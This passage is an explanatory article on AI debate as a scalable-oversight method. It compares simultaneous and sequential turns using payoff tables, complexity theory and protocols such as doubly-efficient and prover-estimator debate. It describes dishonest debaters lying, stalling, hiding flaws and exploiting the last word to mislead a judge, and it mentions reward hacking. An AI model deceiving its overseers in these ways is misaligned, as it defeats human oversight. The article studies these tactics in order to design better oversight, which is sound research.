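# Simultaneous and sequential turns in AI debate

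## How a debate runs when the speakers write together and when they take turns

AI debate is a method for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more than whoever is checking them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, mainly as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, so the debaters learn to say whatever wins. Researchers consider debate a form of "scalable oversight", which aims to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard or too long for the supervisor to check directly.

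Whoever sets up a debate must choose whether the two debaters write at the same time or take turns. The choice determines which claims a debater can answer before the judge decides.

### The basic game

In the original version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads everything and decides who won, following an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass.

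Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of this alone but can follow each step. Ideally the debate continues until one debater sees that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Most experiments instead stop after a fixed number of turns, so whoever writes the final turn has the last word and can make a claim that the opponent has no chance to answer.

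Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a liar who faces a competent opponent should usually lose, and training should push both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, which might hold in one setting and fail in another. The claim also assumes that the opponent can reply. If a debater lies in a turn that nobody can answer, the lie goes unrefuted even if it would have been easy to refute.

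In the 2018 proposal, nobody has to lie, and both debaters may argue for the same answer. Most experiments simplify this by assigning one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Experimenters also often give the debaters information that the judge lacks. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a science-fiction story while the judge saw only the arguments and the quotations in them.

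### The two formats, step by step

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines both formats by what each debater can read before writing. The debaters are called Alice and Bob, and each takes one turn per round, with three rounds by default.

In the simultaneous format:

1. Alice and Bob each write an opening. Each has seen the question and the two answers, and nothing that the other has written.
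2. Both openings go into the transcript.
3. Each writes a second turn, having seen both openings but not the other's second turn.
4. Later rounds work the same way. In round 3, for instance, each debater has seen everything from rounds 1 and 2.
5. After the last round the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In the sequential format:

1. Alice writes her opening, having seen only the question and the two answers.
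2. Bob reads Alice's opening and then writes his own.
3. Alice reads Bob's opening and writes her second turn.
4. Bob reads that turn and writes his second.
5. They go on alternating. Bob writes the final turn of the debate, and the judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer.

In a simultaneous format, neither debater sees the other's new turn before writing their own. A computer may generate Alice's text a minute before Bob's, but the format is still simultaneous as long as the program keeps Alice's new turn out of Bob's prompt.

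### Three kinds of order

"Who goes first" can mean who picks an answer first, who writes first, or whose text the judge reads first. These are easy to confuse, but a designer can set each more or less independently.

In the 2018 game, both debaters name their answers before the argument starts, and the paper's one experiment suggests that this matters a good deal. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that saw only those pixels. One debater had to be honest and the other had to lie. In one version, the liar named a false digit in advance. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could switch to whichever one the revealed pixels made easiest to support. With four pixels and no advance commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With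 commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%. Making the liar commit therefore cut the honest debater's disadvantage from moving first from about 17 percentage points to about 3. This is a toy game with a search algorithm playing both sides, but it suggests that a liar gains most from speaking second when it has not yet had to commit to an answer.

Other designs assign the answers differently. In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer the model itself would give, and the antagonist argues for the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked one model to choose a side before each sequential debate. That model also spoke first, but a protagonist could instead write second or at the same time as its opponent.

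Writing order is what the two procedures above describe: who has seen what before composing a turn.

Reading order, the order in which the turns appear to the judge, still exists when the debaters write simultaneously, because the transcript has to put one argument first. Kenton and colleagues always printed Alice's argument above Bob's, in both formats. A judge that tends to favour whatever it read last would therefore favour Bob even in a simultaneous debate, where Bob could not see Alice's latest turn or adapt his own to it.

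With simultaneous turns a researcher can do something about this, because neither turn in a round refers to the other and the two can change places on the page. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, put the debaters in random order for the judge. Khan and colleagues had their language-model judges read every debate twice, once in each order. (They also showed each debater a transcript with its own arguments on top, so one and the same debate existed in several layouts.)

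Swapping the page order doesn't work for sequential debates. As Carro and colleagues point out, Bob's turn answers what Alice has just said, so neither turn would make sense if his were printed above hers. Swapping gave them 24 verdicts per question from 12 simultaneous debates, but they got only 12 from 12 sequential ones. The best they could do for the sequential format was to reverse who opened, which produces a new debate with new arguments.

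So if Bob wins too often in a sequential debate, the cause could be his extra information, his last word or his appearing second on the page, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone. Position can also work against Bob. Carro and colleagues found that a language-model judge leaned towards the second debater, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges leaned towards the side that spoke first.

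### Counting the replies

The two writing orders differ in how many opposing turns each debater can answer over a debate of *k* rounds. A debater can answer an opposing turn if they have seen it before writing a turn of their own.

In a simultaneous debate of *k* rounds, Alice sees Bob's turn from each round before she writes in the next. She can respond to his first *k* − 1 turns but not his last, and the same is true for Bob.

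If Alice goes first in a sequential debate, she can answer all of Bob's turns except his last. That is *k* − 1 turns, the same number as in a simultaneous debate. Bob can now also answer Alice's last turn, so he can answer all *k* of hers.

| Debate | Turns Alice can answer | Turns Bob can answer | Final turns left unanswered | Longest chain of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round, simultaneous | 0 | 0 | both | 1 turn |
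| 1 round, sequential | 0 | 1 | Bob's | 2 turns |
| 3 rounds, simultaneous | 2 | 2 | both | 3 turns |
| 3 rounds, sequential | 2 | 3 | Bob's | 6 turns |
| *k* rounds, simultaneous | *k* − 1 | *k* − 1 | both | *k* turns |
| *k* rounds, sequential | *k* − 1 | *k* | Bob's | 2*k* turns |

A debate in which the speakers take turns always has exactly one more reply than a debate with the same number of rounds in which they write together. That extra reply is the only one in a one-round debate and one of five in a three-round debate.

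In an invented example, a judge wants to know whether the town library is open this Monday. Only the debaters can read the library's printed notice, which says that the library opens on Mondays and closes on public holidays. This Monday is a public holiday, but a line at the bottom of the notice says that the lending desk will open until noon that day. Alice argues for the true answer, "open", and Bob argues for "closed".

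Suppose they write one round simultaneously. Alice quotes the Monday hours, and Bob quotes the rule about public holidays. Neither has answered the other, though Bob's point happens to damage Alice's, and a judge who doesn't know about the line at the bottom will probably pick "closed". Alice could have opened with that line if she had guessed what Bob would say, so the result of a simultaneous opening can depend heavily on how well the debaters guess each other's arguments.

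If they instead write one round sequentially, with Alice first, she quotes the Monday hours again. Bob reads this and tells the judge that the ordinary timetable she quoted doesn't apply that day. Alice can't respond, and "closed" wins more firmly than before. If Bob goes first, he cites the holiday rule, Alice answers with the line at the bottom, and "open" wins. The facts and the debaters are the same in both cases, so only the speaking order changed the verdict.

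Three simultaneous rounds give Alice a chance to recover. The openings are as before. In round 2 she presents the line at the bottom, while Bob, who has seen only her opening, explains that the ordinary timetable doesn't apply. In round 3 Bob has seen the line and lies about it, saying that it covers the returns slot and that the desk stays shut. Alice is writing her last turn at the same time, and she tells the judge that Bob has no reply to the line. That was true when she wrote it, but by the time the judge reads it, Bob has replied. Neither debater has a turn left to answer the other's last claim.

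The exchange moves faster in three sequential rounds with Alice first. Bob attacks the timetable in round 1. In round 2, Alice produces the line and Bob responds with his lie about the returns slot. Alice still has a turn in which to quote the line word for word, including the mention of the lending desk. Bob then uses the final turn to claim falsely that the library has withdrawn the notice, and Alice has no chance to contradict him. Alice can therefore refute the lie that survived the simultaneous debate, but not Bob's new one. A careful judge might discount a new claim made when nobody is left to test it, but experiments are needed to find out whether real judges do.

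In the example, the two formats also differ in how deep a single line of argument can go. Speakers in a simultaneous debate can't reply to each other until the next round, so the longest chain of claim, reply and counter-reply in three rounds has three turns (holiday rule, line at the bottom, returns slot), and Bob's and Alice's threads run side by side. The sequential debate follows one thread through all six turns. The 2018 paper's case for debate depends on following one disputed point until it is simple enough for the judge to check, and the sequential format follows that point through twice as many turns for the same amount of text.

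These numbers all count opportunities to reply, and a debater limited to 150 words per turn, as in the experiments of Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, may leave some unused. Whether debaters use them also depends on their instructions. In their prompts, Kenton and colleagues advise both Alice and Bob to plan their own case in round 1, list the opponent's biggest flaws in round 2 and rebut the opponent's critiques in round 3. If Bob writes second in round 1, he can see Alice's opening, but the planning steps for that round don't include attacking it, though the judging criteria mention counterarguments. Carro and colleagues gave their second debater the transcript in the first round and an instruction to analyse the opponent's arguments critically. Sequential experiments can therefore differ in how strongly they push the second debater to use the extra reply.

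### Mixed and author–critic formats

Some debates combine the two procedures. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates between people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns in that order. With two or more rounds, this mixed format allows as many replies as a fully sequential debate, since B sees all of A's turns before finishing. However, B can't shape an opening around A's.

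In that design, the judge saw neither debater's latest turn until both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who it was. The judge also decided after each round whether to continue, and continuing slightly lowered the judge's own score. Debater B therefore could not be sure which turn would be the last. That probably helps, because, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) observes, a debater who is certain that no reply is coming can get away with much bolder claims.

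In the author–critic format used by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice wrote a solution to a mathematics problem and Bob wrote a critique of it. A weaker model then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction *r* of the judge's votes that went to her, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. The turns have to be sequential because Bob needs a solution to critique. Bob speaks last in the two-turn version, but a three-turn version adds a final rebuttal by Alice.

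Here the order of answers is the same as the order of writing, because Alice gives her answer in her first turn and that answer sets what the two argue about. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which the critic reads the solution and may agree with it.

### Turn order in the 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe alternating turns throughout their main argument. They explain in a footnote that they refer to Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) partly because they will also consider versions with simultaneous turns, which they discuss in a short section on symmetry.

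The paper argues that debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other can't refute. It is easy to make their ability equal by having the same network play both sides, but alternating turns could still give the first debater a sizeable advantage or disadvantage. The paper leaves open which it would be, but predicts that the effect would at least be measurable and offers three remedies.

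One remedy is to have both debaters write at the same time. The game is then symmetric in what the debaters know, but it may be noisier or harder to learn, since each debater has to prepare for moves it can't see. The judge still reads one debater's text before the other's, so the reading order also needs to be random or swapped.

Another way to balance the order is to hold two debates on each question, with Alice first in one and Bob first in the other, and to ask the judge who did better overall. This balances both writing order and reading order and keeps the long chains of reply, but the judge has twice as much to read. Later experimenters have also often run each question twice, though not always for this reason. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues did so to swap the answers when comparing debaters' skill, because some answers are easier to defend. Swapping the answers doesn't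 balance the order unless the debaters also swap places in it.

The third remedy comes from the board game Go, where the second player receives 6.5 extra points, known as komi, to make up for moving second. A judge could apply a similar correction in a debate, but only by giving graded scores instead of a win or loss, and Irving and colleagues admit that they don't know how to ask people for such scores. Someone would also have to measure the size of the advantage, which may vary with the kind of question and the judge.

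The paper also proposes asking for the judge's opinion after different statements in the debate, a check that applies directly to the advantage of speaking last. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side near the end, the debate has not converged and the method is not working. On that view, a large advantage for the last speaker may be a sign that the debate stopped too early, and making the turns simultaneous would hide that sign without fixing the problem.

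## What speaking order changes when both sides play perfectly

In a zero-sum game, hearing the opponent's statement first never hurts a player who uses it perfectly, because the player can ignore it. How much it helps depends on how the judge reacts to each pair of arguments.

### The value of moving second

Suppose each debater makes a single statement. Alice can rest her case on a statistic or on a witness, and Bob can attack either one. Both debaters know the judge well enough to predict the probability that Alice wins in each case:

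| | Bob attacks the witness | Bob attacks the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cites the statistic | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Alice cites the witness | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If Alice speaks first, Bob attacks whatever she cites. She would then win 30% of the time with the statistic and 40% with the witness, so she cites the witness.

If Bob speaks first, he has to attack evidence that nobody has mentioned yet. If he attacks the witness, Alice cites the statistic and wins with probability 0.8. If he attacks the statistic, she cites the witness and wins with probability 0.7. Bob therefore attacks the statistic, and Alice's probability of winning is 0.3 higher than if she had spoken first.

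If they write at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. Alice shouldn't always cite the witness, because Bob would come to expect it and she would be back at 0.4. She does better with a mixed strategy, choosing her statement at random with set probabilities. Say she cites the statistic with probability *p*. She then wins with probability 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) if Bob attacks the witness, and 0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) if he attacks the statistic. At *p* = 3/8 both equal 0.55, so she gets 0.55 whatever Bob does. Bob can hold her to 0.55 by attacking each piece of evidence half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the most Alice can secure always equals the least Bob can hold her to when both players can mix freely.

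Mixing helps Alice only because Bob can't see which statement she drew. If she mixed but spoke first, Bob would read her statement and attack it. She would then get 0.3 three-eighths of the time and 0.4 otherwise, an average of about 0.36. If Bob knew her probabilities but not her draw, she would still get 0.55. Simultaneous writing protects debaters only to the extent that they are unpredictable. A language model that always opens the same way is in effect moving first against any opponent that has learned to predict its opening.

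The general rule, for any table *M* with Alice choosing the row *x* and Bob the column *y*, is

max over *x* of (min over *y* of *M*(*x*, *y*)) ≤ min over *y* of (max over *x* of *M*(*x*, *y*)).

The left side is what Alice gets by moving first (0.4 above), and the right side is what she gets by moving second (0.7). To see why the left side is never larger, take the row Alice would choose if she went first and the column Bob would choose if he went first. The number where they cross is at least the lowest in that row, which is the left side, and at most the highest in that column, which is the right side. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* concludes from this inequality that a debater never does worse by moving second than by moving first.

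### When the order makes no difference

Now give Alice a signed contract instead of the statistic:

| | Bob attacks the witness | Bob attacks the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows the contract | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Alice cites the witness | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If Alice goes first, she shows the contract, Bob attacks it, and she wins with probability 0.8. If Bob goes first, he attacks the contract, Alice still shows it, and her probability of winning is the same. It is also the same if they write at the same time. Game theorists call this cell a saddle point because it is the lowest number in its row and the highest in its column, so neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

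Bob's best attack still depends on Alice's argument here, since he would attack the witness if she cited one. But citing the contract is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so he can predict her argument. Order matters only when no two arguments are best replies to each other, which can happen only if each debater's best argument depends on what the other says.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyzes speaking order in a simple model called feature debate. Each argument reveals one true fact about the world, and the judge updates correctly on each but hears only *N* facts from each side. If the answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the judge reaches the truth in either order. If it depends on more than *N* facts, the judge's final estimate can depend on who starts. Suppose the estimate would be 0.4 when the debater arguing for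 a high number opens and 0.7 when that debater replies. If a coin flip decides who opens, every answer between 0.4 and 0.7 is equally good for the debaters, so the second speaker's advantage limits how precisely the debate can settle the answer.

These results don't establish which order is better for judge accuracy, because letting Alice go second helps the judge if she has the right answer and hurts if she has the wrong one. A designer who doesn't know which debater is right might alternate the order between debates. In the first table, that gives Alice an average of 0.55, the same as simultaneous writing, but this is a coincidence. In a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), she gets 0 by moving first and 0.5 by moving second, an average of 0.25, while simultaneous writing gives her 1/3. The 2018 paper suggests both swapped pairs of debates and simultaneous turns as ways to correct an unfair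 order, but the two can produce different win rates even under perfect play.

### Alternating turns as alternating quantifiers

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed judge. Researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, study what a designer could achieve by choosing the best possible judge for each kind of problem.

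Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H*. Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question *q* is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. *H* reads the question and the transcript and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. The debaters have unlimited computing power, but *H* has to run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

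If Alice says *x* and Bob then says *y*, Alice can force a win exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every", so the formula means that Alice can make some statement *x* for which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. If Bob speaks first, the condition becomes ∀*y* ∃*x*, and Alice may choose a different *x* for each *y*. The first condition implies the second, but not vice versa. This is the minimax inequality again, applied to a table of ones and zeros.

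Each extra turn adds a quantifier. With no debaters, the judge can settle the questions in P, which an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. With one statement from Alice, it can settle the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Two turns give Σ₂P and *n* turns give ΣₙP, which are levels of the polynomial hierarchy. If Bob opens instead, *n* turns give ΠₙP. Most complexity theorists expect ΣₙP and ΠₙP to differ, so for a fixed number of turns, who opens probably changes which questions a debate can settle.

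If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE, which are those an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, credits this equivalence to Chandra and colleagues, who proved it decades before anyone proposed AI debate. At this length it hardly matters who opens, because adding an empty first turn swaps the roles and keeps the number of turns polynomial. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, find that changing who opens changes the number of bits the judge has to read by at most one.

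Irving and colleagues illustrate such a debate with the task of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 180 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must also say how many are below 512, which fixes her count for each half of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks a part with a wrong count, and they continue until a single number is left after ten exchanges. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. Doubling the range adds only one exchange, so a short debate can settle a count that would take far too long to do in full.

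In each exchange, Bob needs to see Alice's counts before he names a half. If he had to name one first, she would put the error in the other half. If they wrote at the same time, he would have to guess which half had the error, and his chance of guessing right all ten times would be 1 in 1,024.

In a simultaneous debate with enough rounds, a debater can wait to see the opponent's argument before answering it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines debate in general as simultaneous, but points out that this includes turn-taking, because the debaters can alternate in sending empty messages. A simultaneous format can therefore do whatever a sequential one can, using about twice as many rounds, provided the judge ignores anything said out of turn.

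### One simultaneous round

If each debater makes one statement without seeing the other's, neither can wait for a later round. The matching complexity class is S₂P, introduced by Ran Canetti and, independently, by Russell and Sundaram in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP* (1995). Russell and Sundaram were responding to a question from Uriel Feige about debaters who lack full access to each other's strategies.

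A question belongs to S₂P if there is a polynomial-time judge, using no randomness, for which the side with the right answer always has a statement that wins against everything the other side could write. That side is Alice if the true answer is yes and Bob if it is no. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) calls these winning statements "irrefutable". Because they exist, the judge's table of ones and zeros always has a saddle point, so the side with the right answer would win even if it had to go first, and neither debater needs randomness.

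Russell and Sundaram's proof shows how a debate without replies can settle problems beyond NP. As a simplified example, suppose a problem comes down to a hundred questions of the form "is there a route through these towns shorter than so many kilometres?", where each question depends on the answers before it. Alice and Bob each write out all hundred answers and attach a route to every "yes". The judge reads down both lists until they first disagree. Their earlier answers match, so both debaters are answering the same question at that point. The judge measures the route attached to the "yes". If it is short enough, the debater who gave it wins, and otherwise the other does. An honest debater always wins without seeing the opponent's list, because the judge can find the first disagreement by comparing the two lists.

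This argument shows that S₂P contains every question that a polynomial-time algorithm could settle if it could get the answer to any NP question in one step. Russell and Sundaram also prove that S₂P lies inside both Σ₂P and Π₂P. One sequential round can therefore settle every question that one simultaneous round can, whoever opens, and probably more. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* cites a tighter limit from Cai, who showed that a randomised algorithm that never errs could quickly answer any question in S₂P if it too could get answers to NP questions in one step.

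S₂P leaves out the mixed strategies that earned Alice 0.55 in the first table. If the judge and both debaters can use randomness, and the right side only has to win with high probability, the class becomes RG(1) ("refereed games" with one message from each side). *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (Gutoski and Wu, 2010) describes RG(1) as essentially a randomised version of S₂P.

### Refereed games with private questions

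Much stronger results hold if the judge can question each debater in private. Feige and Joe Kilian studied this in *Making Games Short* (1997). In their simplest game the judge sends each debater a question that the other doesn't see, receives an answer from each, and decides. Gutoski and Wu report that this game captures exactly PSPACE. One private question to each side is then as powerful as a polynomially long open debate. (Feige and Kilian call the game one round and Gutoski and Wu call it two turns, so the same class appears as RG(1) in one paper and RG(2) in the other.)

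If the private questioning can last for polynomially many rounds and each debater remembers what they have seen, the class grows to EXP, the set of problems an algorithm can solve in exponential time. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) notes that games between debaters who forget parts of the exchange can decide an even larger class. Feigenbaum stresses that debaters in these hidden-information games must be able to randomize their moves, for much the same reason as Alice in the first table.

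The results rest on different assumptions about who sees what and who may use randomness:

| Debate | Hidden from a debater | Randomness | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* alternating turns, *n* fixed | nothing said so far | none | ΣₙP if the "yes" side opens, ΠₙP if the "no" side does |
| Polynomially many alternating turns | nothing said so far | none | PSPACE |
| One simultaneous turn each, truth always wins | opponent's turn | none | S₂P |
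| One simultaneous turn each, truth usually wins | opponent's turn | judge and debaters | RG(1), which contains S₂P and lies within PSPACE |
| One private question and answer each | opponent's question and answer | judge and debaters | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many private questions and answers | opponent's whole exchange with the judge | judge and debaters | EXP |

The simultaneous format of AI debate hides only the opponent's current turn from each debater, so one round of it corresponds to S₂P or RG(1). The EXP result isn't evidence for simultaneous turns, because it depends on a judge who talks to each debater privately.

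### Why doubly-efficient debate has the solver go first

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have to do an astronomical amount of work to answer a lie that took little effort. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate to avoid this. In it, the honest debater does only a little more work than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited power. The judge needs only a few human judgements, however long the work is.

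Their general definition has the debaters move simultaneously, but their protocols fix an order. In the simplest one, debater A writes out every step of a long piece of reasoning, debater B names one step that is supposedly wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A has to finish writing before B chooses. If B had to name one of a thousand steps while A was still writing, a dishonest A could put the error almost anywhere, and B would guess it about once in a thousand tries. When B reads the steps first, B can find the error every time.

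B also speaks last, but only to point to one of A's steps, which the judge then checks. If A was honest, every step passes, so B loses whichever step it picks. B can't use this turn to introduce a new false claim, as Bob did in the library example. The protocol therefore lets B read A's steps before responding, without giving B the usual advantage of speaking last.

A second protocol handles judgements that people disagree on, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. For each step, A states the probability that a human would say yes. If B objects, the judge asks several human raters and compares their answers with A's number. If A said 75% and about three-quarters of the raters say yes, A wins.

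The debaters move in sequence when B has to check A's stated probability, but they move simultaneously if B doesn't object and the protocol has to draw a yes or no at that probability. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and records a yes if the result is no larger than A's probability. A debater that saw the other's number first could choose a number that produces any result it wanted, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues collect the numbers from separate copies of the models that can't communicate.

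### Who leads in prover–estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate needs A to write out an argument complete enough for a human to check in full. A recursive debate like the one about primes is much shorter, since the debaters break down only the disputed part, but it has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A fast test tells Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. He would have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Bob moves second and has seen everything Alice wrote, but this doesn't help him because he can't work out the best reply.

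Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing what the second player has to do. Alice, the prover, first answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for the answer. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim under discussion into smaller claims.
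3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. Alice picks one of them for the next round.

In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability with human judgement. Alice earns points when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent or wrong, but only if she named the direction of the error. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If he knows that one of ten claims is false but not which one, he can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01.

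Bob sees Alice's claims before he gives his probabilities, and Alice sees those probabilities before she chooses where to go next. In the last round, Alice has to state the underlying facts without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't fit her answers to what came before.

The paper's analysis uses a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. The leader first commits to a strategy that covers every situation, and the other player, the follower, sees that strategy and chooses the best response. Committing first in this way is different from speaking first in a debate.

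Alice leads because the two players need different guarantees. An honest Alice who knows the answers can commit to her strategy openly, because it does well against any Bob, however powerful. Against a dishonest Alice, the proof has to supply a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this Bob by consulting Alice's strategy repeatedly, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, so that number has to stay small. They conclude that in every approximate equilibrium with Alice leading, she answers nearly all questions correctly.

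The result holds only if Alice can break her argument into claims she can answer, and if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, since a few bad studies wouldn't overturn it. A long mathematical proof often isn't stable, because one false step ruins it. The protocol rejects true but unstable arguments because it can't tell them from false ones. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects the error.

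### What the theorems assume about judges and training

In all these results, the judge is a fixed rule that the debaters can't corrupt. The 2018 theorem lets the designer choose the judge to suit the problem. In doubly-efficient debate, people answer questions about single steps, and their typical answer counts as the truth. This allows for random disagreement, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when people consistently get some questions wrong.

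The minimax inequality compares the same table under different orders of play, so it also assumes that the judge's reaction to a pair of statements doesn't depend on which came first. Suppose the judge in the first table gives whoever speaks first an extra 0.2. Alice would then get 0.6 by going first and only 0.5 by going second, so going second would become a disadvantage. This can happen even when both sides play perfectly, and only measurements on real judges can show how large the effect is.

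The theorems also assume that both sides play as well as the proof requires, and they don't show whether training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and hope, but do not prove, that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would settle near an equilibrium. They also describe how it could fail to settle. The debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer meet any, and then start losing to the next liar that training produces.

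## What a speaker gains by seeing the opponent's argument first

A payoff table can show how much a debater gains by speaking second, but not how the debater uses the advantage. The second speaker mostly writes a tailored rebuttal, meaning a reply fitted to what the opponent has just said. This can help an honest debater expose an error or a dishonest one adjust a false story. Whether sequential turns help the judge depends largely on which of these works better.

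### Why an honest debater wants to reply

The argument for sequential turns needs four premises:

1. A case for a wrong answer contains at least one false or misleading claim.
2. The honest debater can't tell in advance which claim the opponent will choose.
3. After hearing the claim, the honest debater can find the flaw and explain it within one turn.
4. The judge can follow the explanation and will hold the flaw against the debater who made the claim.

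If all four hold, an honest debater who has seen the opponent's argument can spend the whole turn on the false claim. A debater who writes without seeing it has to spread the same number of words over everything the opponent might say, most of which will never come up.

Irving and colleagues rely on a strong form of premise 4. In their game, a debater can win by showing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, because otherwise a short debate couldn't settle a large question. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find their rule unintuitive. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the emotionally convincing one.

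Premise 3 is probably the most doubtful. An argument can contain an error that neither side can find, as with the claim that a very large number is prime. A debater can also raise problems that take longer to dismiss than to raise. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* models this as stalling, where the dishonest debater reveals one fact that makes the true answer look wrong, and the honest debater must use one or more turns to reveal the facts that cancel it. Being able to reply doesn't help the honest debater much if these replies take up every turn.

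When both debaters do address the same claim, the judge can also learn from what one of them leaves unanswered. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so by not revealing it he in effect admits that she is right. The judge can infer this only because Bob heard the claim and had a chance to respond, which he wouldn't have in a single simultaneous round.

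### How a dishonest debater uses the same information

A true account has to match the facts, so an honest debater will give roughly the same one whether they speak first or second. A debater defending a wrong answer can often choose among several false stories, each of which conflicts with a different piece of evidence. If they speak first, they have to pick one and hope the opponent doesn't produce the evidence against it. Speaking second lets them rule out the stories that conflict with what the opponent has shown and choose one that depends on something the opponent left out. If they also have the last word, the opponent can't supply what was missing.

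Carro and colleagues consider the second speaker's extra reply and last word an unjustified advantage. A later study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), used simultaneous turns to avoid favouring the second speaker.

But adjusting a story can also commit a speaker to further false claims, as the photograph game shows. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't accept this, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob's new story fits what Alice first said, but it commits him to false claims about the surrounding picture. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, provided the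 players knew how to play. A photograph helps the honest side because it has so many details to check a story against. Alice also needs another turn after Bob's adjustment, which she wouldn't have if he spoke last.

### The same dispute in three orders

An invented case shows both uses of a reply. A vase reached its buyer in pieces, and a judge has to decide whether the courier dropped it or whether it already had a crack when he collected it. In fact the courier dropped it. Alice argues for that answer and Bob argues for the crack. Only the debaters can read the file, which holds about forty documents. They can quote from it but can't alter the quotations. Three of the documents matter:

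- a photograph that the seller took that morning, showing the front of the vase intact
- the courier's collection note, which reads "checked on all sides, no damage"
- a repair bill from March for a crack in the front of a vase, with a stock number that belongs to a different vase

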